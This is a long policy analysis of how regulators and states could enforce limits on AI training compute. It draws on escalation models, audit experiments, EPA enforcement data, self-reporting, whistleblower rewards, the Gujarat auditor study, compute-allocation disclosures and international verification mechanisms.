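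Suppose the regulator audits a quarter of the light group and all of the strict group each year. It only warns developers it catches in the light group, but fines those it catches in the strict group $50 million. It returns one in four developers in the strict group to the light group after a clean audit. At a discount rate of 10%, V₁ is $420 million and V₂ is $300 million. A developer caught hiding a run in the strict group loses its chance of returning that year, which adds 0.25 × $120 million ÷ 1.1, or about $27 million, to the effective penalty. The expected loss from hiding a run there is 0.8 × $77 million, or about $62 million. This slightly exceeds the $60 million gain, although the expected fine is only $40 million.

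Each year, 20% of the light group moves to the strict group and 25% of the strict group moves back. In the long run, about 56% of developers are in the light group and 44% are in the strict group. With ten developers, the regulator does 5.8 audits a year, which cost about $11.7 million, and developers hide about 5.6 runs. If the regulator spread the same number of audits evenly, developers would hide ten runs.

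Fining first offenders would weaken this scheme. If the regulator also charged the full $50 million fine in the light group, developers would gain less from being in that group, and the expected loss from hiding a run in the strict group would fall to about $58 million. Developers would then hide runs in both groups. Heyes points out that private lawsuits against polluters can cause the same problem, because they penalise firms that the regulator has deliberately let off.

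The scheme also depends heavily on what each developer stands to gain. Raymond (1999) objects that Harrington's results rely on all firms being identical and having known compliance costs. The next table applies the example's audit rates and fines to developers with different gains.

| Gain from hiding a run | 5.8 audits spread evenly over ten developers | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $23 million | Always honest | Hides 56% of the time |
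| $23 million to $63 million | Always hides | Hides 56% of the time |
| More than $63 million | Always hides | Always hides |

Escalation improves results only for developers in the middle row. It makes developers with little to gain less honest, because the regulator only warns them the first time it catches them. A regulator that doesn't know which row most developers are in can't tell whether escalation would help.

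The regulator would also have trouble defending the policy. In the model, everyone in the light group cheats and everyone in the strict group complies, yet the regulator does most of its audits in the strict group. An outsider could reasonably think it had mixed up the two groups.

Raising the cap on fines would increase compliance more than escalation would. With a maximum fine of $75 million, yearly audits of all ten developers would deter every $60 million violation at a cost of $20 million. Escalation is mainly useful to a regulator that can't get its legislature to raise the cap.

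### A laboratory test

People respond to leverage, but less sharply than the model predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had 114 Purdue University students choose repeatedly whether to comply with a rule. Inspectors checked 20% of the light group, with a fine of 50 experimental dollars, and 50% of the strict group, with a fine of 300.

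In the most relevant test, compliance cost 200, more than the strict group's expected fine of 150. The model predicted that nobody in the strict group would break the rule when a clean inspection gave a 90% chance of leaving it, but 37% of choices there were violations. When the chance was 10%, the model predicted that everyone there would break the rule, and 49% of choices were violations. In the 90% version, about nine in ten choices in the light group were violations, where the model predicted that everyone would cheat.

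Leverage also reduced violations where the model predicted it would have no effect. When compliance cost 375, breaking the rule was always more profitable, but a better chance of leaving the strict group still reduced violations in that group from 81% to 64%. Cason and Gangadharan attribute the gap between the model and the results to ordinary mistakes, which people made less often when they were expensive. Risk aversion did not explain the gap. As in the inspection-game experiments, the students had far more practice (61 choices each) than an AI developer would get.

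### Persuasion before punishment

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) sets out the best-known practical version of escalation. They picture enforcement as a pyramid, with the regulator starting at the bottom by trying to persuade a firm to comply. If that fails, the regulator moves up to warning letters, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, then suspending and finally revoking the firm's licence. It moves back down when the firm cooperates. They argue that punishing firms that meant to comply makes them resentful, while persuasion alone lets other firms take advantage. Persuasion works better if firms know that the regulator can take away a licence.

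Harrington's regulator is also lenient at first, but it uses leniency as a privilege that firms can lose. His firms cheat whenever it pays, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite expect many firms to comply willingly if the regulator treats them well. Heyes describes related research suggesting that people become less willing to do something voluntarily when others try harder to force them.

Persuasion seems right for a developer that discloses its work but uses the wrong utilisation figure. The regulator can explain the counting rule and ask for a corrected report. Persuasion would be a poor response to a secret data centre, because hiding one is deliberate. A regulator should therefore choose its first step by the kind of violation, and start with milder steps only where an innocent explanation is plausible.

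A regulator can also trade leniency in one area for compliance in another. *Regulatory dealing*, a paper Heyes co-wrote, offers this as a rival explanation of Harrington's puzzle. In Heyes's example, a firm faces two rules that each cost 15 to follow, and the maximum fine for breaking either is 10. If the regulator punishes every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20. If the regulator offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm accepts, because it then pays only 15. An AI regulator might similarly overlook late paperwork from a developer that opens its chip logs. But if both models can explain why lightly punished firms comply, that pattern is weak evidence for either.

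### Repeat polluters under the Clean Air Act

The best field evidence on escalation comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) enforcement of the Clean Air Act. The EPA designates plants with serious or repeated violations as "high priority violators" and inspects and fines them more. A plant loses this status only after fixing every outstanding violation. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how much the system achieves.

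According to a 2019 draft of the paper, Blundell and colleagues followed 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. The EPA and state agencies treated the three groups of plants very differently.

| Status of plant | Chance of an inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

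Some of the difference in fines may reflect worse violations. To separate the effects, Blundell and colleagues built a model in which a plant that has broken the rules decides each quarter whether to invest in cleaner equipment. They used the timing of plants' investments to estimate how much plants disliked fines, inspections and high priority status. In one version of the model, plants disliked the status alone as much as a fine of $10,900 a quarter, possibly because it hurt their reputation.

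They then simulated what plants would do if regular and high priority violators paid the same fines. With total fines unchanged, pollution damages rose by 164%. Keeping damages at their original level required 519% more in fines. In the draft, which had slightly different main figures, making fines escalate more steeply than they already did had only a small effect.

These outcomes come from a simulation, because the EPA never stopped treating repeat violators more severely. The simulation removed only the escalation of fines, so high priority violators still received more inspections than other plants. It also assumes that plants correctly judged how the regulator would treat them, and most of the observations lacked detailed pollution data. The direction of the result is more believable than the exact percentages.

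Applying the study to compute is harder still, because the plants in its model aren't hiding anything. Violations happen by chance, the plant and the regulator discover them at the same time, and the plant then decides when to pay for repairs. The study is therefore good evidence that escalation makes firms fix known problems sooner. That effect might carry over to a developer with poor compute logs, but the study provides little evidence about whether a developer would admit to a training run the regulator doesn't know about.

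### One violation may be enough

Harrington's model assumes that a developer will want to hide runs repeatedly. But a single hidden run could sometimes be enough, for example if the resulting AI model wins a market or provides training data for every later model.

The threat of staying in the strict group doesn't deter a developer that needs to cheat only once. Suppose a hidden run is worth $500 million, the regulator can't take this gain away afterwards, and the developer has no reason to hide another run. In the light group, the developer would hide the run at once, because it would have only a 20% chance of being caught and would pay no fine if it was. In the strict group, hiding the run immediately would be worth $460 million, which is $500 million minus an expected fine of $40 million. Reporting truthfully until it returned to the light group and hiding the run then would be worth about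 $357 million today.

Escalation has an even more basic problem when a limit is meant to prevent dangerous models, because the first violation may cause the harm. In the example, the regulator catches a developer on its fifth hidden run, on average. That might be tolerable for missing paperwork, but a hard limit needs a penalty that deters the first violation.

Escalation also deters less when opportunities to cheat are far apart. The example works only if the developer's discount rate between one opportunity and the next is no more than 15%. A developer that discounts the future at 10% a year but can profitably hide a run only every two years has a rate of 21% between opportunities, so it would hide runs even in the strict group. A start-up that might not survive the year would discount the future even more heavily.

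Firms can also escape a bad record by restructuring. Heyes cites evidence that large American corporations limit their liability by putting their most environmentally risky work into subsidiaries with few assets. A developer in the strict group could move its staff, chips and models to a new company. Leaving the strict group immediately would be worth $120 million to the developer, so it would restructure if doing so cost less than that, then start hiding runs again.

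The regulator could attach the record to the people who control the company, and to its chips and models, so that the record stays with them under a new owner. It could also start every new company in the strict group, which would remove the advantage of starting again under a new name. But a genuine newcomer would then face yearly audits for four years on average, even if it passed every one.

Auditing a violator's earlier years may work better than auditing its later years more often. Cason and Gangadharan describe a tax experiment by Alm and colleagues (1993) that compared the two. When getting caught led to audits of later years, people could cheat until an audit found them and then report honestly until the extra audits ended. When it led to audits of earlier years, they couldn't escape this way, and compliance was higher. Cason and Gangadharan note that regulators usually can't check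 a factory's past emissions. Past computing is easier to check if the regulator holds hashes of the developer's records. If a run on declared chips had a 20% chance of being discovered in each of five yearly audits, and these chances were independent, the chance of discovery across all five audits would be 67%.

### From an anomaly to a ruling

Escalation can also happen within a single investigation. This version doesn't depend on a past violation, so it can work against a developer that cheats only once.

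*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives innocent reasons why a record might not match its hash, such as a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a chip's memory or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. The draft cites the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs. It proposes that both sides agree on a series of increasingly deep investigation steps, ending in a finding of technical error or malice, but it leaves the design of those steps open and invites suggestions from readers.

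A domestic regulator could escalate in three steps, first sending written questions, then checking job logs and rerunning the declared work, and finally visiting the site and interviewing staff. Suppose 100 anomalies include 10 hidden runs, and each step clears 80% of the honest cases but wrongly clears 5% of the hidden runs.

| Step | Cost per case | Cases examined | Honest cases still open afterwards | Hidden runs still open afterwards |
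|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | $20,000 | 100 | 18 | 9.5 |
| Job logs and reruns | $200,000 | 27.5 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Site visit and interviews | $2 million | 12.6 | 0.7 | 8.6 |

The process reduces the share of suspects who are honest from nine in ten to fewer than one in ten. It costs about $33 million, compared with $200 million for visiting every site. But it also wrongly clears 14% of the hidden runs, so extra steps are worthwhile only while they clear many more honest developers than guilty ones. As with second checks on a classifier's flags, the steps have to use different kinds of evidence.

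Each step needs a deadline, after which the case moves to the next step, so that developers can't stop the process by failing to answer. Missing records are harder to deal with, because they can make it impossible to tell error from intent. The regulator could make record-keeping a separate duty and penalise developers for missing records, which would settle the case without accusing anyone of a lie the regulator can't prove.

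Testing the equipment beforehand makes excuses easier to judge. If tests show that one record in 1,000 fails to match by accident, the chance of ten or more accidental mismatches in a sample of 1,000 is about one in nine million. This assumes the faults are independent, so an auditor who finds ten mismatches should first check whether one broken device caused them all.

Regulators should require a correction but no fine when they find an error, and impose the full penalty when they find intent. Repeated errors could justify more frequent audits until the developer fixes its systems. This is a milder use of the strict group and resembles what the Clean Air Act study measured.

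The three steps also have to be quick, because an investigation that takes a month for each step could outlast the training run. Under a hard limit, the regulator would need the power to pause a suspicious run while it investigates, at least from the second step onwards. Pausing honest runs is expensive, and with these figures 18 of the 27.5 cases that reach the second step are honest.

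## What do voluntary disclosure, whistleblowers and outside auditors add?

Voluntary disclosure, whistleblowers and outside auditors can give a regulator information that its own inspectors would probably miss. Smaller penalties for developers that report their own violations can encourage disclosure without making it more attractive to hide a training run. Staff can expose a secret run that no instrument would detect. Outside auditors help much less if the developer chooses and pays them. The evidence comes from economic theory, studies of American environmental and securities enforcement, and a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in India, while the work on compute consists only of proposals.

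### A smaller penalty for owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the discount for a confession should be. In their model, some people break the rule despite the risk of an audit, because they gain more than they expect to lose. In the terms used here, a developer that hides a run and stays silent expects to lose a × d × F. The regulator offers a penalty of exactly that amount to anyone who confesses before an audit:

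confession penalty = a × d × F

A developer that has hidden a run now loses the same on average whether it confesses or not, and the regulator can make confessing the better choice by charging slightly less. A developer still deciding whether to hide a run faces the same expected loss as before, so the offer doesn't weaken deterrence. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to audit developers that have confessed.

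In the running example, the audit probability is 25%, the detection rate is 0.8 and the penalty is $300 million, so a developer that hides a run expects to lose $60 million. Suppose that eight of ten developers would gain $40 million by hiding a run and the other two would gain $100 million. The eight report truthfully and the two hide their runs. If the regulator offers a reduced penalty of $60 million to developers that confess, the two confess, and the eight still report truthfully because $60 million is more than they would gain. The regulator then does an average of two audits a year instead of 2.5, which saves $1 million. It also learns about both hidden runs, whereas audits alone would have had only a 20% chance of catching each one. For a compute regulator, knowing about the runs is probably worth more than the saving.

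The result still holds when audits make errors. If audits wrongly penalise 3% of the honest developers they check, an honest developer expects to lose $2.25 million a year. Breaking the rule and confessing then costs $57.75 million more than complying. This difference equals a × (d − e) × F, as in the original deterrence condition. But the model has the uncomfortable implication that if every guilty developer confesses, any developer an audit then penalises is innocent.

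A developer might also confess to a small violation to hide a large one. Kaplow and Shavell would therefore still audit people who admit to lesser offences, though less often than people who admit to nothing. The next table applies their method to the example, adjusted for audits that catch only 80% of lies.

| What the developer reports | Penalty it pays at once | Audit probability |
|---|---|---|
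| No violation | None | 25% |
| A small overrun | $20 million | 18% |
| A large hidden run | $60 million | 0 |

The regulator doesn't need to audit a developer that admits to the worst violation, because the developer has nothing worse to hide.

### Who would still stay silent?

Developers can treat a confession penalty as the price of breaking the rule. In the example, the two developers with $100 million to gain break it, pay $60 million and keep their models. This may be acceptable under a reporting threshold, because they would still have to carry out the duties they had avoided. Under a hard limit, the regulator would in effect be selling permission to exceed it.

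If the regulator made developers give up the model when they confess, few would come forward. Suppose a developer has already trained a forbidden model worth $60 million, and staying silent would break even on average. If it confesses, pays $60 million and loses the model, it ends up $60 million worse off than if it had stayed silent. It would confess only if it thought detection had become much more likely. For example, if a disgruntled employee resigned and the chance of a sanction rose to 50%, staying silent would lose it $90 million on average, compared with $60 million for confessing.

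The discount should shrink as the evidence grows. Kaplow and Shavell argue that someone who confesses when the police know little should get a larger reduction than someone who waits until the police have a strong case. A compute regulator could charge a developer $60 million for a hidden run if the developer confesses before names are drawn for audits, and $240 million if it confesses after being selected, since an audit would then catch the run with a probability of 0.8.

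Developers whose hidden runs are hardest to detect have the least reason to confess. At an undeclared site with a detection rate of 0.05, a developer expects to lose only $3.75 million by staying silent, so it won't pay $60 million to confess. If the regulator lowered the penalty for confessing to $3.75 million for everyone, developers could hide runs on declared chips and then confess for that smaller amount.

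Confessions also save little where instruments monitor chips continuously. Kaplow and Shavell make this point about traffic police, who would need just as many officers on the road to deter other drivers even if some admitted to speeding. The regulator also has to pay to process every confession. In the example, each confession saves an average of $0.5 million in audits, but without confessions the regulator would have processed only the one hidden run in five that it caught and fined. The saving disappears if a case costs more than $625,000 to process.

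### Early repair and corrected figures

In 1999 the economist Robert Innes added another argument for self-reporting, which is that offenders who confess can start repairing the harm immediately, while those who stay silent often leave it unrepaired until they are caught. For a hidden training run, repair could mean testing the model before release or securing it against theft. With audits alone, the regulator could require these precautions for only about one hidden run in five.

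Since 1995, the EPA has offered lower fines to companies that report their own violations. A company that finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it promptly and fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The EPA can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rule.

Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that the violations companies disclosed under this policy were typically minor, such as faulty reporting. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement action. These findings fit the theory. If the regulator never audits anyone, the expected penalty for staying silent is zero, so companies have no reason to confess and pay even a reduced penalty. Discounts are therefore a poor substitute for audits, and they seem most likely to encourage companies to disclose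 small violations.

However, small violations will be common under a compute rule. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the assumption of 40% utilisation, then finds from its logs that its chips achieved 50%. The corrected figure is 1.125 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU threshold. Fining developers for such corrections would give them a reason not to check their logs. The regulator would do better to waive the fine, apply the duties from then on, and recover what the developer saved by complying late.

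The same terms would suit a developer that corrects its figure because the regulator has clarified a counting rule. Penalty-free corrections would let developers report doubtful cases before they turn into disputes. But a developer that left out an entire run should pay the full confession penalty, because such an omission is rarely an honest mistake. The regulator should also limit how often a developer can correct its figure without penalty, or some will underreport every year and correct the figure only when an audit looks likely.

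### Tips from staff

A whistleblower can reveal a training run on chips that the regulator doesn't know exist. If w is the chance that a tip leads to a sanction, and tips are independent of audits, then

chance of a sanction = 1 − (1 − a × d) × (1 − w)

Suppose w is 15%. For a hidden run on declared chips, with a = 0.25 and d = 0.8, the chance of a sanction rises from 20% to 32%. For an undeclared site with d = 0.05, it rises from 1.25% to 16%. With a $300 million penalty, the developer's expected loss at the undeclared site rises from $3.75 million to $48 million, which is still less than the $60 million gain. A w of 19% would deter the developer.

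A w of 19% is plausible if many people know about the run. If 50 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one tip is 39%. If half of all tips lead to a sanction, w is about 20%. If only ten people know, w is about 5%. A developer hiding a run therefore has reason to tell as few people as possible, but this is difficult because the run needs engineers, electricity and someone to approve the spending. The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because colleagues with the same loyalties and fears don't decide independently.

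California's SB 53 protects staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the computing cluster is more likely to notice a hidden training run but may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would probably protect that engineer for reporting a suspected violation to the authorities. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, still lists whistleblower protections among the laws that Congress should pass.

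Legal protection may not be enough for employees who own shares in their company, since a scandal could make those shares worth much less. American securities law therefore offers money too. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects.

Rewards of this kind seem to work. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In healthcare, where employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, they exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) found that accounting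 fraud became less likely at companies newly covered by the SEC's reward scheme, compared with companies that similar state laws already covered.

If the reward is a share of the fine, a small fine produces a small reward. Under the SEC's percentages, California's maximum fine of $1 million would bring a whistleblower no more than $300,000, which some AI engineers earn in less than a year. The fine would also fall just short of the SEC's minimum for a reward. By contrast, ten per cent of a €600 million EU fine would be €60 million. A regulator with low maximum fines could instead pay fixed rewards from its own budget.

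Personal liability discourages managers from signing false reports, but a manager who has already signed one risks punishment by coming forward. A regulator could offer immunity to the first person who reports a hidden training run. In a paper on corporate crime, Angelucci and Han examine whether sanctions should be lower when employees report their own misconduct. They note that leniency schemes for companies often also protect the employees involved, while separate schemes for employees are rare. A scheme that only the company can use gives a frightened manager little reason to contact the regulator before the company does.

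Some tips will be mistaken or malicious, and large rewards may attract more such tips. A tip should therefore prompt an investigation that begins with written questions, as an anomaly would, and should never establish guilt by itself.

### Who pays the auditor?

Pollution audits in Gujarat show how badly outside auditing can fail. Since 1996, many of the state's more polluting factories have had to submit a yearly report from an independent auditor, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The other rules looked strict. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for inaccurate work. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

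*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this arrangement. It ran at the same time as the experiment with extra inspections in Gujarat. The researchers put about half of 473 plants into a reformed system, left the others in the usual one, and had engineering colleges repeat some of the auditors' measurements.

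| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) | A central fund, 45,000 rupees ($900) on average |
| Did auditors expect repeat measurements? | No | Yes, for a random 20% of readings |
| Did pay depend on accuracy? | No | Yes, in the second year |
| Share of readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

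Auditors in the usual system appear to have made up many of their figures. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particle pollution, but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. The usual fee was also less than the cost of taking all the required samples, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

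Many of the audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one. These firms became more truthful when a plant could no longer dismiss them for an unwelcome result and someone might repeat their measurements, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. But the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Honest audits therefore reduced the worst violations without making most violators comply. They could do this only because the regulator acted on evidence. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in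 ten of the plants.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They expect the parts to depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a plant could still bribe a randomly chosen auditor. If plants chose their own auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with repeat measurements. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the bonus began, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so something else may have caused the jump.

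### Illinois and evaluators inside companies

Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, and California plans to register auditors. Gujarat already had both measures when its audits were failing. If AI developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do, both states will have something close to Gujarat's usual system. To copy Gujarat's reformed system, a state would have to collect fees from developers, assign the auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat some of the work.

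This would be harder for compute than for pollution. In Gujarat, the second team typically measured a plant's pollution ten days after the auditor did. A training run may have finished by then, so a second team would have to rely on records that the developer can't alter, such as hashes of its network traffic. Random assignment also helps less if only a few firms are qualified to audit developers. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and others argue that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Having more auditors would make each one easier to replace and allow more audits.

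Anthropic committed in September 2026 to having third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could have better access than auditors who visit once a year. They might notice a large cluster that is busy while listed as idle on the official schedule, and a developer can't easily pause a run until they leave.

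The Gujarat reform did not change auditors' access, though. Whether embedded evaluators report honestly will also depend on who selects them, who pays them, who can end the arrangement and whether anyone checks their work. Because the commitments are voluntary, the companies could keep control of all these decisions.

Working inside a company could also make evaluators more sympathetic to it. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In their own study, though, better incentives made the same auditors much more truthful. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, whereas embedded evaluators would see the developer's staff every day. Rotating evaluators between companies and having a public body pay their salaries would reduce the risk, though some expertise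 would be lost.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

An auditor who checks only the compute declared for a model can miss a run that the developer has labelled as something else. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide all their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland states medium confidence in the post's arguments.

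Lifland wants to slow the development of more capable AI rather than enforce a fixed limit on training compute. He argues that if a rule delays only the training runs, companies will keep improving their methods, and progress could then jump when a regulator approves the next run. But the same disclosures would help enforce a compute limit, because a developer that has to account for all its chip-hours can hide a run only by misclassifying it or by using chips that the auditor doesn't know about. Lifland therefore wants auditors to check both that the visible compute matches the report and that none is hidden elsewhere.

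Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could account for its computing use. It would log every workload in GPU-hours, with details such as who ran it, when, on what type of chip and with what data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI tools and human reviewers would then sort the workloads into those that help make AI more capable and those that don't. The company would also estimate how much of its hardware sat idle.

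The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classified as unrelated to capabilities, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. If 10% of the compute in that category were misclassified, the sample would very probably include some of it, but the company could describe a misclassified project in a way that made it seem unrelated to capabilities.

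In an example from Dean and Larsen, research and training that improve capabilities use 66% of a company's compute before a slowdown and 20% during one. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate, though not from a trial, that with additional measures auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure.

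An error of 6% is too small to hide the difference between a company that uses 66% of its compute on capabilities and one that uses 20%. It would matter more under a cap of 10%, which Lifland gives as an example. If the error is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reported 10% might be using 16%.

A 6% error in allocation reports is too large for enforcing a limit on a single run. A company with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, and 6% of that is 7.5 × 10²⁵. The company could complete a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven weeks while staying within the error in every report. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 16 months, by which time competitors might have moved well ahead. Allocation reports could therefore help to enforce a high limit at a company of this size, but enforcing a low one would still require checks on individual runs.

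Classifying work will also cause disputes because, as Dean and Larsen concede, capabilities work is hard to define precisely. They would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Like counting safety training towards a compute limit, this closes a loophole but could discourage safety research.

False reports also need a penalty. Dean and Larsen suggest first putting compute figures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires from large developers. This could bring false figures under the law's clause on false statements, though the fine would still be small. They would then move the figures to a channel with more serious liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect executives and directors who are liable for the figures to check them more carefully, but acknowledge that leaders could still lie or be deceived by their own staff.

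Financial filings have already provided some useful figures on computing spending. Anthropic's filing for its planned stock-market listing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went on training, research and internal use. But the filing doesn't disclose how Anthropic decides the split, and regulators can't identify an individual training run from six-month spending totals.

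Companies may also tell investors less than a regulator needs to know. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 AI-related reports that companies filed on the SEC's form for announcing major events. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. A required compute table would leave less room for this than a written announcement, as long as someone outside the company defines the categories.

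The main independent objection is legal. A reader commenting on an earlier compute-allocation proposal from the AI Futures Project pointed out that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, so an agency that demanded reports on it would have a weak legal basis, and that passing a new law could take too long. Companies could still publish the reports voluntarily, and the disclosure that California's expert panel recommended in November would cover some of the same information. IFP is more cautious about slowing AI down and criticises "pacing" as vague, but it wants government and industry to develop verification technology together and to build a data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify. A trial there, with one team trying to hide training and another trying to find it, could test the 6% estimate.

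## What changes when the party under-reporting is a state?

When a state under-reports its training compute, no court can fine it, so the penalty is whatever other states do in response. Responding usually hurts them too, which makes the threat less believable, and they have to respond before the hidden training run ends. An agreement between states therefore needs faster detection and stronger evidence of violations than a domestic law does. States have never agreed on a compute limit, so what we know about enforcing one comes from game theory, the history of arms control and desk studies of verification.

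### The penalty is another state's decision

If the United States or China broke a compute limit they had agreed on, the nearest thing to a court would be the UN Security Council, where both have a veto. The other side would have to choose its own response. It could withdraw from the agreement, train larger models itself, or impose sanctions such as a ban on chip sales.

In the deterrence condition, the penalty F becomes r × L. Here r is the chance that the other side responds soon enough to matter, and L is what the response costs the violator:

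a × (d − e) × r × L ≥ G

Suppose a state gains 100 from hiding a run, in whatever units it measures its security, and would lose 400 from a response. If hiding the run raises the chance of a finding by 50 percentage points and a response is certain to follow, the expected loss from a response is 200, which outweighs the gain of 100. If the other side responds to fewer than half of findings, the state comes out ahead by hiding the run.

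The chance of a response may well be low, because every option has a price. Withdrawal frees the violator from the limit and ends the inspections. Training larger models costs money and adds to the danger that led both sides to agree on a limit. Sanctions take sales away from the responding state's own companies. A state that weighs these costs will respond only if

confidence that the violation is real × harm the response prevents ≥ cost of responding

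If a response would prevent 300 units of harm but leave the responding state 120 units worse off, that state has to be at least 40% sure that a violation occurred. A flag from a classifier that is right one time in four would not be enough. If the response would prevent only 100 units of harm, the state would do nothing even if it were certain, and a violator that knew this would have little reason to fear a response.

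Smaller responses are more believable because they do less harm to the state that carries them out. For example, two states could agree that if one exceeds the limit, the other may exceed it by the same amount. This would restore the balance without ending the agreement, but it would also allow more of the training they had wanted to prevent. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, recommended agreeing in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

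No response will deter a state that expects the hidden run to give it a lasting and decisive lead. If the state is right, the other side will be too weak to penalize it much afterwards, and L will be close to zero.

### Detection has to come early

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It plans its inspections to detect diversion of roughly the amount a first bomb might need, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The deadline for detection depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. It is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

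A compute agreement could copy this approach. The amount would be the limit itself, and the deadline would depend on how many chips a site has. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, while 10,000 need about 293 days. Suppose inspectors take 20 days to notice a hidden run and the two governments take another 30 to agree on what happened. The larger site would have finished three weeks before they agreed. The smaller site would be harder to find, but the governments would still have about eight months to respond before it finished.

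Late detection is also worse for compute than for nuclear material. A state can hand back diverted plutonium, and inspectors can weigh it, but nobody can prove that a state has deleted every copy of a trained model.

### What inspectors would check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes how two rival governments could check each other's training. Inspectors would first locate the chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. A less intrusive method would verify each chip's location by how quickly it responds to servers in known places, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the response.

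The next step is to show that these chips are not doing a large training run. Each data centre would keep a register of its chip-hours and show that too few are unexplained for a violation. Inspectors could test the register by rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also restrict the connections between chips, which would not require seeing any code. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, 128 chips can exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. They could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but could not efficiently join a larger training run, in which chips constantly exchange corrections to the model.

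*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own if states built it fully.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records traces of its own work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
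| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total compute, and secure computers check that the declared work is real and adds up to it | States would have to build the sensors and the trusted computers |
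| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately and have some incentive to do so | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

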